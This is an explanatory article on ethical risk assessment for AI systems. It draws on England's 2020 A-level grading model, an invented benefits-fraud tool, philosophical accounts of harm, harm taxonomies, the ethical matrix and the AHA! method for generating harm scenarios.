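# Ethical risk assessment for AI systems: identifying harm scenarios before deployment

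## What an ethical risk assessment is and when it is done

An organisation carries out an ethical risk assessment before it builds or releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The assessment sets out who the system could harm and how, how severe and how likely each harm is, and what the organisation will do about it. The method comes from safety engineering, where makers of machinery and medical devices list what could go wrong with a product and how they will prevent it. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, describe the ethical version as the same approach extended to psychological, social and environmental harm as well as physical harm.

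### England's A-level grades in 2020

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. Students still needed grades, because universities choose their entrants largely by A levels, which students normally sit at eighteen. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, designed a statistical model to produce the grades, and the exam boards ran it.

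Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the grading method. Teachers submitted the grade each student would most likely have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. A model predicted how many students at each school would get each grade, using the school's past results in the subject and the earlier attainment of its current students. The exam boards then assigned the predicted grades in rank order. For large classes, they therefore used the teachers' rankings but not their grades.

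Ofqual overrode the teachers' grades because they would have raised the share of A*, the top mark, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year, and because some schools had graded more generously than others. Small classes gave the model too little data, so Ofqual kept the teachers' grades where fewer than five students took a subject, and blended them with the model's grades for larger groups of up to fifteen.

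Students received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades and raised about 2%, according to Ofqual. Four days later, after protests, Ofqual gave every student the higher of the two grades. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) covers 246,110 of the candidates and reports that 68% gained at least one grade from this reversal. The model had taken three or more grades in total from 10.3% of the candidates studied.

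Fee-paying schools gained most, partly because they have many small classes. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. It is less clear whether poorer students as such lost more. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues write in *AHA!* (2023) that the algorithm harmed them disproportionately, but the figures in Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) are mixed. Compared with teachers' grades, the model reduced the share of students at grade C or above by 10.4 points for the third from the poorest areas and 8.3 points for the third from the richest, but it reduced the share at grade A or above more for the richest third. Noden and colleagues found no link with socio-economic background after adjusting for school and subject.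 However, that adjustment largely removes differences between schools, and the model worked school by school.

A few plain questions in the spring would have revealed much of this: what grade an outstanding student would get at a school where nobody had done well before, which schools teach the small classes that would keep their teachers' grades, and what a student with a wrong grade could do before the university gave the place away. Some of the answers were already public. Ofqual (2020) had announced on 22 May that the model would ignore any trend of improvement in a school's results, and that students could not appeal against their teachers' grade or ranking. In July, members of parliament (MPs) passed on concerns about pupils at new and improving schools, as BBC News' *GCSE and A-level results 'could be affected by bias'* reported.

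Ofqual had foreseen several of the harms. BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reports that an internal paper of 1 May warned of widespread dissatisfaction. When Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, gave evidence in September to the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020), one MP put the share of strong students at weak schools at about 0.2%, which would be some 500 of the candidates whom Noden and colleagues studied. Taylor replied that the problem had taken up much of Ofqual's time and that Ofqual had planned to deal with it through appeals. Under that plan, each of these students would discover the error on results day, with a university place at stake.

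The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review of all four UK grading schemes, called the concerns about individual grades predictable. The exam regulators had checked results mostly in aggregate. Where they tested public acceptance, they asked mainly about how grades were calculated, not how the calculation would affect a particular person. Taylor gave the MPs an example of how results that look normal in aggregate can affect individuals. Of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 will miss it in a normal year by doing badly on the day. A model that reproduces the normal total has to deny an A to about 200 students who never sat the exam.

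Every option open to Ofqual involved some harm. Taylor argued that unadjusted teachers' grades would have treated disadvantaged students worse, relative to others, than the model did. An assessment could have shown ministers who would lose out under each option while they still had a choice, although it could not have removed the trade-off.

### Terms, and an invented example

Regulators broadly define an AI system as software that derives outputs, such as predictions, rankings, recommendations or text, from the data it receives, which people or other systems then act on. Ofqual's model was simple by current standards. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that people use "statistical model", "algorithm" and "AI" interchangeably, and addresses its lessons to public bodies using any of them.

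An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A city receives 20,000 benefit applications each year and uses a tool to rank them by suspicion of fraud. The tool flags 1,000 of them for checks, and the city stops payment for six weeks during each check.

The company that develops such a tool and puts it on the market is the provider, and the city that uses it is the deployer. A stakeholder is anyone who affects the system or is affected by it. In the invented case, the direct stakeholders are the officials who use the tool's ranking and the applicants it ranks. An applicant's children and landlord are indirect stakeholders because the tool affects them through the applicant.

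A harm is a setback to the interests or rights of a person, a group or society, and a hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that could lead to one. It is a hazard if the invented tool ranks an honest applicant among the 1,000, and a harm if the applicant then cannot pay the rent. Risk combines the severity of a harm (how bad it would be) with its likelihood. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises writers on AI for using "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, although safety engineers keep them apart. The distinction is useful because a team can identify a hazard before it can estimate how often the hazard will arise.

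Khlaaf also argues that a system can do harm while meeting its specification, so showing that it works as intended does not show that it is safe. With the A-level model, for example, grades rose most in subjects with many small classes, and Ofqual reported this as a sign of the approach "operating as intended". Similarly, the invented tool could flag exactly 1,000 applications a year, on time and without a fault in the code, and still leave honest families without money for six weeks.

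### The steps of an assessment

An assessment begins by describing the system and how it will be used. Khlaaf borrows from self-driving cars the idea of an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions under which a system is meant to behave properly. Khlaaf argues that without one, a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risks. The description must also cover what people do with the output. In the invented city, the ranked list causes harm only through the rule that stops payment, and a description of the software alone would leave that rule out.

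The team then lists harm scenarios. Each one briefly describes who is harmed, the system behaviour that causes the harm, the circumstances, the steps that lead to it and the result. The team rates each scenario for severity and likelihood, then decides whether to change the design, add a safeguard, accept the risk, or drop all or part of the system. It records the scenarios, ratings and decisions in a risk register, with an owner and a review date for each. The team revises the assessment when the system or its use changes, or when new evidence comes in.

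Winfield and Winkle divide ethical risk assessment into three stages: identifying the hazards, judging the risks, and choosing measures against them. *Achieving a Data-Driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* (Felländer, Rebane and colleagues, 2022) divides it into six phases modelled on ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management.

Winfield and Winkle applied their version to an invented product, an internet-connected teddy bear called RoboTed. It has cameras for eyes, a chatbot, and a child-minding function that lets parents watch, listen and speak through it. One risk they identified was that a child would play with the bear obsessively, so they proposed investigating a function that makes it "need to sleep". Another was that a child could not tell whether the bear was talking by itself or a parent was listening in, so they proposed using the parent's own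 voice in child-minding mode. They saw no adequate safeguard against parents coming to rely on the bear as a minder, and recommended removing the child-minding function. Because they invented both the toy and its problems, the exercise doesn't show that a real team would find as much. They say the process is subjective and may not expose every risk.

### Why the work starts in discovery

Discovery is the stage at which a team works out what problem it is solving and for whom, before it commits to a design. Changes are easy at this stage. Winfield and Winkle, for example, could delete the bear's child-minding function with one line in a table because nobody had built the bear yet. Later changes are harder because the organisation has signed contracts, trained staff and connected the software to other systems, and people have come to depend on it. Buçinca and colleagues therefore built their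 tool for generating examples of harm so that product teams could use it before committing resources that make it difficult to change course.

An assessment done in discovery has no system to study yet. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a young technology but knows too little about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, changing the technology has become expensive and slow.

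Ofqual faced both halves of this problem. According to BBC News, the options in March 2020 were to delay the exams, hold them with social distancing, issue certificates based on teachers' assessments, or calculate grades with a model. Ofqual ranked the model behind holding or delaying the exams, but the education secretary chose the model. At that point nobody knew how generous the teachers' grades would be, since schools did not submit them until June. When the grades arrived, three months after the model was chosen, Ofqual looked for extra rules to catch anomalies, but its lawyers advised that such rules would be arbitrary and impossible to justify.

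The dilemma is real, but a team can know more at the start than it suggests. Before anyone writes code for the invented tool, the city can work out that 1,000 checks a year, each lasting six weeks, will stop 6,000 weeks of payments. It can also ask what a household on benefits does without six weeks' income, and whether it could keep paying during the check. The city will need a working model and real applications to learn how many of the 1,000 checks will fall on honest households, and whether the tool will pick out some kinds of household more than others.

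Repeating the assessment addresses this gap in knowledge. Winfield and Winkle recommend a first round within the design team and later rounds that include users as the product goes through trials. *How do you identify ethical risk?*, a training card for British defence projects, likewise recommends that teams discuss ethics from the earliest stage of a project and throughout. But organisations often carry out the assessment only once, which *RAI Risk Assessment*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists as one of the method's drawbacks.

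Repeating the assessment doesn't address the other half of the dilemma, which is that changes become more expensive over time. A later assessment may describe a harm precisely when the remedy is already unaffordable. Collingridge advised favoring reversible decisions. In the invented case, the city might test the system on past applications without stopping any payments, or sign a contract that it can leave after a year. It would have to arrange either of these at the start, which is another reason to begin the assessment in discovery.

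### Neighbouring kinds of assessment

An organisation may mistake another check it already runs, such as a data protection impact assessment, for an ethical risk assessment. European and British law requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Because this assessment starts from the data, it can miss people the system holds no data about, such as an applicant's landlord in the invented city.

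A model evaluation measures how well the software performs on test cases. Ofqual tried 11 or 12 versions of its model. In 51 of the 55 A levels it tested, the chosen version came within one grade for more than 90% of students. An evaluation like that doesn't measure how an error affects the person who receives it, and a single grade can decide a university place. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes impact assessment as covering the second- and third-order effects that follow when people use a model for its main purpose.

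Felländer and colleagues warn against confusing risk management with auditing. An audit compares a system or an organisation with set criteria, often after release, and misses any harm the criteria leave out. Khlaaf objects that most audits of algorithms examine general properties of a system and ignore the conditions of its use.

Companies also assess risks to themselves, such as lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. These assessments miss harm to people who cannot sue, complain or go elsewhere, which is often true of people who depend on a city for benefits. Risks to the company and risks to other people do overlap. Felländer and colleagues mention lost reputation as a consequence of neglecting ethics, but the eight risks on their list, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and denial of public services, are harms to people outside the company.

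### Origins

Studying consequences before acting is older than AI. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead. Human rights impact assessment applied the same idea to the people a business affects, and spread after the United Nations endorsed its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Winfield and Winkle point to another precedent, the research ethics committee, which weighs the risks of a study before it begins.

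In April 2016, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a standard for robotics, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), better known as BS 8611. Winfield and Winkle think it is almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in the field. It is guidance, not a code of practice, and it defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. It lists 20 ethical hazards and risks, including deception, addiction and loss of employment, under the headings of societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The RoboTed exercise found hazards missing from the list, including weak security and a lack of data logs for investigating accidents. BSI withdrew the first edition in March 2023 and replaced it with *BS 8611:2023* (2023). BSI explained that the new edition revised the parts that help users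 identify ethical risks because new types of robot had brought new hazards.

Standards for AI in general came next. Canada's government had already released the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for automated decisions. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework, and the international standards bodies issued ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts general risk management to AI. ISO/IEC 42005 later added guidance on assessing the impact of a single AI system, and the EU AI Act legally requires some assessments.

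## What counts as a harm, and how a harm scenario is written

A team that lists harms has to decide which effects count as harms. The definition of harm as a setback to someone's interests or rights does not specify what to compare the person's situation with. Philosophers disagree about the right comparison, and the choice matters most when a new system replaces people who were already making mistakes at the same job.

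### Accounts of harm

Suppose clerks in the invented city used to pick the 1,000 applications for fraud checks, and the tool now picks them. Of the 20,000 applicants, 2,000 have irregular earnings, for example because their shifts change from week to week. The invented figures below show the number of honest applicants whose payments the city stops each year.

| Group | Wrongful checks under the clerks | Wrongful checks under the tool |
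|---|---|---|
| 2,000 applicants with irregular earnings | 80 (4%) | 300 (15%) |
| 18,000 other applicants | 720 (4%) | 300 (1.7%) |
| All 20,000 | 800 (4%) | 600 (3%) |

The tool makes a quarter fewer errors, but applicants with irregular earnings now face almost four times the risk they faced before.

One way to judge this is to ask who is worse off than they would have been without the tool. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account, and *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes it as the most widely accepted definition. In Hanna's formal statement of it in *Harm* (2015), an event is overall harmful for a person if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The account compares outcomes for each person, so the tool can harm some people even though it makes 200 fewer errors overall. If the clerks' mistakes and the tool's are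 unrelated, only about 24 people a year would face a wrongful check both with and without the tool. The tool would then harm about 576 people and spare about 776 others.

The 24 people are a problem for the counterfactual account. The tool leaves each of them without money for six weeks, but the clerks would have done the same, so on this account the tool has not harmed them. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, gives a starker case in which Al breaks Tim's nose, but someone else would have broken it if Al had not been there. It seems absurd to conclude that Tim suffers no harm. Unruh argues that the counterfactual account captures intuitions about whether one person has harmed another, but is a poor test of whether someone is in a harmed state at all.

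The result also depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. *Counterfactual harm* recommends measuring against a specific default action or policy, which need not be inaction. The tool harms 576 people if the city takes the clerks as its default, and all 600 if the default is to keep paying during a check. England's A-level grades in 2020 raised the same difficulty. A student whose grade the model lowered was worse off than under the teacher's grade, but not necessarily worse off than after an ordinary exam, because teachers' grades were higher overall than past results.

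Another test is whether someone is worse off than before. On this temporal account, a claimant who received money last month and receives none this month has suffered a harm, and nobody has to guess what the clerks would have done. The account is hard to apply to people who were never better off, such as Unruh's example of a patient born with a painful condition or, similarly, an applicant who has been destitute all her life. Unruh therefore combines it with a non-comparative account, so that people suffer harm if they are badly off or if their well-being is lower than it was. On this hybrid account, a delayed payment can make an existing harm worse by prolonging it. However, the hybrid account doesn't show whether the tool or something else is responsible for a harm, and it doesn't count any improvement the tool makes over the clerks.

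Another approach is to look for violated rights. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) draw on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between harms, which set back a person's interests, and wrongs, which treat a person unjustly and often violate a right. Either can occur without the other. An automated system that justifiably selects an employee for redundancy harms the employee without wronging them. A hiring algorithm that rejects a qualified candidate for belonging to a protected group wrongs the candidate, even if they would have turned the job down.

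In the invented city, this account directs attention to the 15% error rate. If the city cannot justify exposing people with irregular earnings to that risk, it may wrong all 2,000 of them, including the 1,700 who never face a wrongful check. Diberardino and colleagues similarly argue that a hospital algorithm potentially wronged even Black patients whose own care it did not affect. The algorithm disadvantaged Black patients because it treated the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. But a search for violated rights could miss the 300 other applicants, who lose six weeks' money even if the city had reasonable grounds to check each of them.

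Diberardino and colleagues advise developers not to build a system if they can reasonably anticipate that it will do a wrong, which they define as morally indefensible treatment. The advice is hard to apply to a disputed case, because people would disagree about whether the city can defend the 15%.

A team listing harms can include anyone who would lose something, be left badly off or suffer an injustice, and note which of these applies, without choosing one account of harm. The comparison with the clerks matters later, when the city decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the team makes that comparison while listing harms, it may record only "200 fewer errors" and overlook the people with irregular earnings.

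### Who decides on a risk and who bears it

A wrong implies that somebody had a duty. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) therefore defines an ethical risk as the possibility that a stakeholder connected to an AI system will fail to fulfil an ethical responsibility towards another stakeholder. The definition covers wrongs as well as harms, and it requires a team to name who owes the duty.

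Douglas and colleagues distinguish the people who decide on a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people exposed to it. One party can hold several roles. The invented city decides to use the tool and keeps the money the checks recover, while honest applicants bear the risk of losing their payments. Douglas and colleagues call such an arrangement a negative externality and point out that it creates a moral hazard, because decision-makers may be more willing to take a risk they don't bear themselves.

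Douglas and colleagues also ask whether the people exposed to a risk have any control over it. Passengers choose to ride in a self-driving taxi, but other road users cannot keep the taxis off their streets. Only traffic law limits the risks the taxi company may expose them to, and Douglas and colleagues call this domination. Benefit applicants are in much the same position, since they need the money and cannot apply to a different city. The city could limit its power over them with a published rule on how long a check may last and a duty to explain each check to the applicant.

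Some of the business literature that Douglas and colleagues review uses "ethical risk" for risks to the organisation itself, such as fraud or damage to its image. A team's choice of meaning would matter less if harm to others reliably led to fines, lawsuits or lost revenue for the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does, using the disclosures of US-listed companies, which must report the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. It compares 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed before and after each one.

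For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to public information. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed no matching risk in its filings before or after. If anything, the study understates the gap, because a general sentence about the company's AI could count as disclosure. A city that used a company's list of risks would probably miss the same kinds of harm.

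### Ready-made lists of harms

Several research groups have published lists of harms that a team can start from. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms in them into five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example from Shelby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | A system withholds resources, opportunities or information from some groups | Software that matches employers with candidates puts men's CVs first |
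| Quality of service | A system works less well for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's privacy, control or well-being | After leaving a controlling partner, a woman finds that a second person is connecting to her car through its app |
| Representational | A system reinforces demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about a group | Searches for first names associated with Black people bring up more adverts containing the word "arrest" |
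| Social system | A system's effects on politics, culture, the economy or the environment build up | Automated accounts create the illusion that a large number of people agree |

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes looking for evidence at three layers: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and its effects on wider systems such as the economy or public debate. For instance, a capability test can show that a chatbot produces false statements. Whether these mislead anyone depends on who reads them and how the product labels them, and whether they erode public trust depends partly on institutions that check facts. The paper is about systems that generate text and images, but the layers also fit the invented tool. The city would examine the tool's error rate, then whether officials treat a high rank as proof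 of guilt, then whether eligible people stop applying.

The AI Risk Repository, a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combines other people's lists of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). It now holds 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks, sorted into 24 risk types under seven domains such as privacy, misinformation and misuse. A separate classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after release.

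The three schemes handle a wrongly stopped benefit payment differently. In Shelby and colleagues' scheme, it is an allocative harm. Weidinger's layers would separate the false flag from the official's response to it. The MIT repository has no specific type for a lost payment, so a team might file it under "lack of capability or robustness", or under "unequal performance across groups" if the errors fall mainly on people with irregular earnings. Lack of robustness is a hazard rather than a harm, so a team that records only that has not yet identified who would be harmed.

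A ready-made list is most useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody on the team has experienced. Even the published frameworks in the MIT repository cover only 8 of the 24 types on average, and the broadest covers 20. Shared names also reduce confusion. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. They had not tested whether outsiders would sort risks into the 24 types consistently, but Allmendinger and colleagues have since provided some evidence that outsiders would. They gave two AI models the same written instructions for classifying a sample of incidents, and the results agreed closely, though both models came from one company and may classify incidents in similar ways for that reason.

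Lists of harms also steer their users' attention. Shelby and colleagues warn that their taxonomy can hinder users' imagination, and that the research behind it mostly reflects Eurocentric views and leaves out the work of community advocates. Data & Society's *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms*, which describes a 2022 workshop, observes that AI governance has focused mostly on privacy and unfairness, the problems for which developers can most easily identify technical solutions. The MIT repository doesn't record how likely or severe its risks are, so it presents rare catastrophes and daily nuisances in the same way.

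More fundamentally, *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* argues that algorithms may change how harms arise, how far they spread and whom they affect more than they change which harms arise. In the invented city, the clerks and the tool both cause the same allocative harm, but the tool has moved much of it onto one group. A team that ticked the box for allocative harm would miss that shift.

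### The parts of a harm scenario

A harm scenario describes the people and events that a harm category leaves out. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a well-formed scenario also identifies where existing safeguards may work or fail, so the scenario form needs an entry for safeguards. The scenario needs to describe the stakeholder in as much detail as the events, because the same event can ruin one person and barely affect another. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains this difference in terms of vulnerability, the attributes or circumstances that make someone susceptible to harm.

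Many first drafts of a risk list include "bias" as a one-word entry. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) treats bias as a source of harm and explains that its consequences depend on who uses the system, where and under what conditions. The word covers several different faults. Representation bias comes from data that leave out part of the population. Measurement bias comes from using a poor stand-in for what the system is meant to measure, and deployment bias from using a system in a setting it was not designed for. Suppose the invented tool has a measurement bias because it treats monthly changes in declared income as a sign of fraud. The team can replace "bias" with the following entry.

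| Part | Entry for the invented tool |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder | An honest claimant who works shifts, rents her home and has no savings |
| System behaviour | The tool places her among the 1,000 because her income changes every month |
| Circumstances | Her rent falls due during the check, and her employer is slow to send payslips |
| Chain of events | An official opens a check, the city stops payment, she waits for the payslips, and she misses the rent |
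| Result | She loses six weeks' payment and falls into rent arrears, which could lead to eviction |
| Existing safeguard | The official can dismiss a flag but sees only the rank; the city pays the missing money after the check, too late for the rent |

"The tool discriminates against vulnerable claimants" gives the city little to investigate, although it sounds more precise than "bias". The full entry contains claims that staff can check, such as how long employers take to send payslips and how often officials dismiss a flag. It also shows several places to intervene. The provider could remove the income signal, the official could see the reason for the rank, or the city could keep paying until it finds evidence of fraud. Continued payment would protect the claimant even if the tool kept making the same mistake.

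A scenario needs to describe the result as carefully as the cause. Users of STPA, a safety method that starts from the losses people consider unacceptable, would call the arrears a loss. The claimant will probably also be anxious for six weeks, and accounts of harm differ on whether that counts. Feinberg counted an unpleasant experience as a harm only if it was bad enough to impede one of the person's interests, whereas the British robotics standard BS 8611 includes anything likely to damage mental well-being. A team can avoid having to settle this disagreement by writing down what the anxiety leads to, for example that the claimant stops sleeping and misses shifts. The team can judge how severe that is later, when it rates the scenario.

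### Harms that fit the form badly

Some people never learn that they have been harmed. Suppose the invented city shares the tool's ranking with its housing office, where staff move high-ranked applicants down the waiting list. An applicant waits an extra year for a flat and assumes the queue is long. Shelby and colleagues discuss a real example, housing adverts targeted by race. People who aren't shown the adverts have fewer homes to choose from, and they don't complain because they don't know what they missed.

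The team can fill in every part of the form for this scenario, but the usual safeguard, a right of appeal, doesn't help someone who doesn't know a decision was made. The harm could also be common even if nobody complains. The safeguard entry should therefore state how people would discover the harm. The city could compare waiting times for high-ranked and low-ranked applicants each year, or tell applicants that it has shared their ranking.

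Other harms are visible only in totals. Each of the 300 wrongful checks on people with irregular earnings looks like an ordinary mistake, and the group's 15% error rate cannot be seen in any single file. Shelby and colleagues note that harms to social systems, too, need not arise from a single incident. To record this hypothetical disparity, the team has to enter the 2,000 applicants as the stakeholder, a year of rankings as the system behaviour and the difference in error rates as the result. It should keep the shift worker's scenario beside this one, because error rates do not show how a wrongful check affects a person's ability to pay rent.

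The form is hardest to use when the people affected never encounter the system. If word of the checks spreads, some eligible shift workers may decide not to apply for benefits. The tool never ranks them, and the city has no file on them. A fall in applications could equally mean that more people have found steady work, so even complete records from the tool would not show that the checks deterred anyone. The city would need outside evidence, such as a survey of eligible households or reports from advice centres. Until it has some, the team should mark that link in the scenario as a guess.

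## Listing harms by asking who is affected

One way to find harm scenarios is to list the people a system affects and ask what each of them could lose. A team can do this during discovery because it requires only a description of the system and its use. The usual tool is the ethical matrix, which researchers have tried to fill in with the help of crowd workers and language models.

### The ethical matrix

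Ben Mepham, a British bioethicist, devised the ethical matrix in the 1990s to assess new technologies in food and farming. It is a table with a row for each group of stakeholders, including consumers, farmers, farm animals, and wild plants and animals. *The role of food ethics in food policy* (Mepham, 2000) uses three principles adapted from medical ethics as the columns: well-being, autonomy and justice. Each cell states what respecting one principle would mean for one group. For consumers, the cells are safe food, a choice of what to eat (which may require labels), and food that everyone can afford. For farm animals, they are freedom from pain and stress, freedom to behave naturally, and recognition of their intrinsic value.

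Mepham applied the matrix to bovine somatotrophin, a genetically engineered hormone that farmers inject into dairy cows every two weeks to raise milk yields by a claimed 10–15%. The benefits are mainly economic. The matrix adds questions that a study of costs and food safety would leave out, such as whether a farmer who dislikes the hormone is still free to refuse it.

Filling in the table doesn't settle what to do. Mepham points out that two people could agree on how much the cows suffer and still reach opposite conclusions, because one rejects any exploitation of animals and the other weighs the suffering against the benefit to people. The Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix* (2019), a guide to the method, warns against scoring each cell and adding up the scores. In the invented city, the tool's lower overall error rate could then offset its higher error rate for people with irregular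 earnings.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who founded the algorithm auditing company ORCAA in 2016, applied the matrix to algorithms, partly in work with H. Gunn. In O'Neil and Gunn's version, which Buçinca and colleagues describe, the rows are still stakeholders, but the columns can be principles such as justice, technical concepts such as accuracy, or bad outcomes such as false positives. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023) gives three steps. First, the auditor defines the use case by specifying who uses the system, on whom, and to make what decision. Second, the auditor asks each group how the system could fail or succeed from its point of view. Third, the auditor measures these concerns to see which are real and which are most urgent. The California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides, adds a fourth step, in which the auditor develops statistical tests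 and remedies for the main risks.

*Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, written by ORCAA staff for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, works through an example similar to the invented tool. A payments company blocks any transaction that its algorithm flags as fraud and freezes the customer's account. Wrongly flagged transactions are a major problem for customers and a moderate one for the company. Missed fraud hurts the company but doesn't matter to honest customers. The auditor colours a cell red if a stakeholder could suffer grave harm or the system would break a firm constraint, yellow for lesser worries and green for none. The colours show who bears the worst outcomes without combining the harms into a total.

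Groups with different concerns get separate rows. The same article discusses Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew in 2023 after it gave users dieting advice. Visitors with an eating disorder need their own row, because they could relapse after advice that would be harmless to other visitors. ORCAA's staff believe that an audit would have prevented the failure, but they drew up this matrix after Tessa had failed, when they already knew which group needed its own row.

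Two stakeholders and two kinds of error give four cells for the invented benefits tool.

| Stakeholder | The tool flags an honest application | The tool misses a fraudulent application |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant who works shifts (direct) | She loses six weeks' payment and falls behind with the rent | A fraudster has already claimed in her name, so the city rejects her own claim as a duplicate |
| Her landlord (indirect) | He receives no rent for six weeks and stops letting to people on benefits | A fraudster claims for a tenancy at his address that doesn't exist, and the city investigates him |

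The first cell holds the scenario the team already had. The cell beside it shows that missed fraud can matter to honest people too. The landlord's decision to turn away people on benefits would harm future tenants, including some the tool never ranked, so future tenants need their own row.

Both columns describe errors, so this table leaves out harms that occur when the tool makes no errors. Mepham's autonomy column might help the team notice one, which is that a shift worker turns down extra hours because she has heard that changes in income lead to checks. She loses wages even if the tool never flags her. Combining both sets of columns would cover both kinds of harm, but four stakeholders and five columns already make 20 cells. The Food Ethics Council advises keeping to about four groups for this reason.

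### Vignettes and AHA!

A team may struggle to fill in an empty cell if nobody on it has been in the situation the cell represents. Social scientists often use vignettes when studying a real situation would be impractical or unethical. These are short fictional scenarios that researchers present to people to learn how they would judge the situation or respond to it. For example, a city can ask people to imagine families' payments stopping instead of actually stopping them. Researchers can also change one detail at a time and compare the answers.

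Buçinca and colleagues combined vignettes with the ethical matrix in AHA!, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI". AHA! starts with a short description of a system and how an organisation will use it, and a language model then proposes stakeholders. For their experiments, the researchers wrote a list of stakeholders for a hiring system by hand, including the applicant's family and future applicants. They gave this list to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example for producing lists for four other systems, then edited the results.

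The next step crosses every stakeholder with every problematic behaviour of the system. The researchers used 16 behaviours, which they built from four choices:

- The system either predicts something that is false or fails to predict something that is true.
- It makes the error once or repeatedly.
- The error is egregious, or the vignette doesn't specify how bad it is.
- The vignette names a type of harm, such as financial strain, or leaves the type open.

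Each combination becomes an unfinished vignette in the second person. For the invented tool, one might begin: "You are the landlord of a benefit applicant. If the system flags your tenant's honest application as suspicious, you may be harmed because". Buçinca and colleagues chose "you" because crowd workers in early trials seemed to engage more deeply than when they read about a third person. They also found that some vignettes had to explain what would happen after the prediction, because otherwise both people and the model described ways to misuse the system instead of its consequences. A vignette about the invented tool would therefore have to mention that the city stops payment.

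Finally, crowd workers and GPT-3 completed the vignettes, with three answers from each source. The five systems handled hiring, loan applications, content moderation, disease diagnosis and the monitoring of employees' messages for toxic language. The researchers rejected about 40% of the crowd's answers as careless or irrelevant, asked for new ones, and ended up with 98 trusted workers. The crowd and GPT-3 together produced 4,113 examples of harm, of which the researchers judged 7% to be nonsense or not a harm. They sorted the rest into more than 50 kinds, such as lost opportunities or damaged relationships. The table shows how many kinds each source found for the average stakeholder.

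| System | Crowd alone | GPT-3 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring employees' messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Content moderation | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Disease diagnosis | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Loan applications | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

Some of the gain from combining the two sources comes from having twice as many answers. Six answers from the crowd might also have covered more kinds of harm than three. But GPT-3 gave more examples of lost resources, poor service and reduced well-being, while the crowd gave more examples of legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning treatment of groups.

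The type of error also affected the answers. When a system failed to detect toxic language, both the people and the model described more demeaning treatment of groups. When it wrongly flagged someone, they described more lost opportunities and resources. Repeated errors drew much the same answers as single ones. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their wording was too subtle, since in some vignettes it changed only from "a post" to "posts". Even with clearer wording, a vignette about one person may be a poor way to discover a harm that is visible only across many cases.

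The researchers then interviewed nine people with expertise in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. Each interviewee brainstormed harms for a system before seeing AHA!'s list. All nine found sensible harms on the list that they thought they would have missed, such as the stress on content moderators. They disagreed about when to use the tool. Some saw it as a starting point for teams with no training, while others wanted teams to think for themselves first so that they wouldn't just copy the list into a form. Buçinca and colleagues mainly recommend it as a second check.

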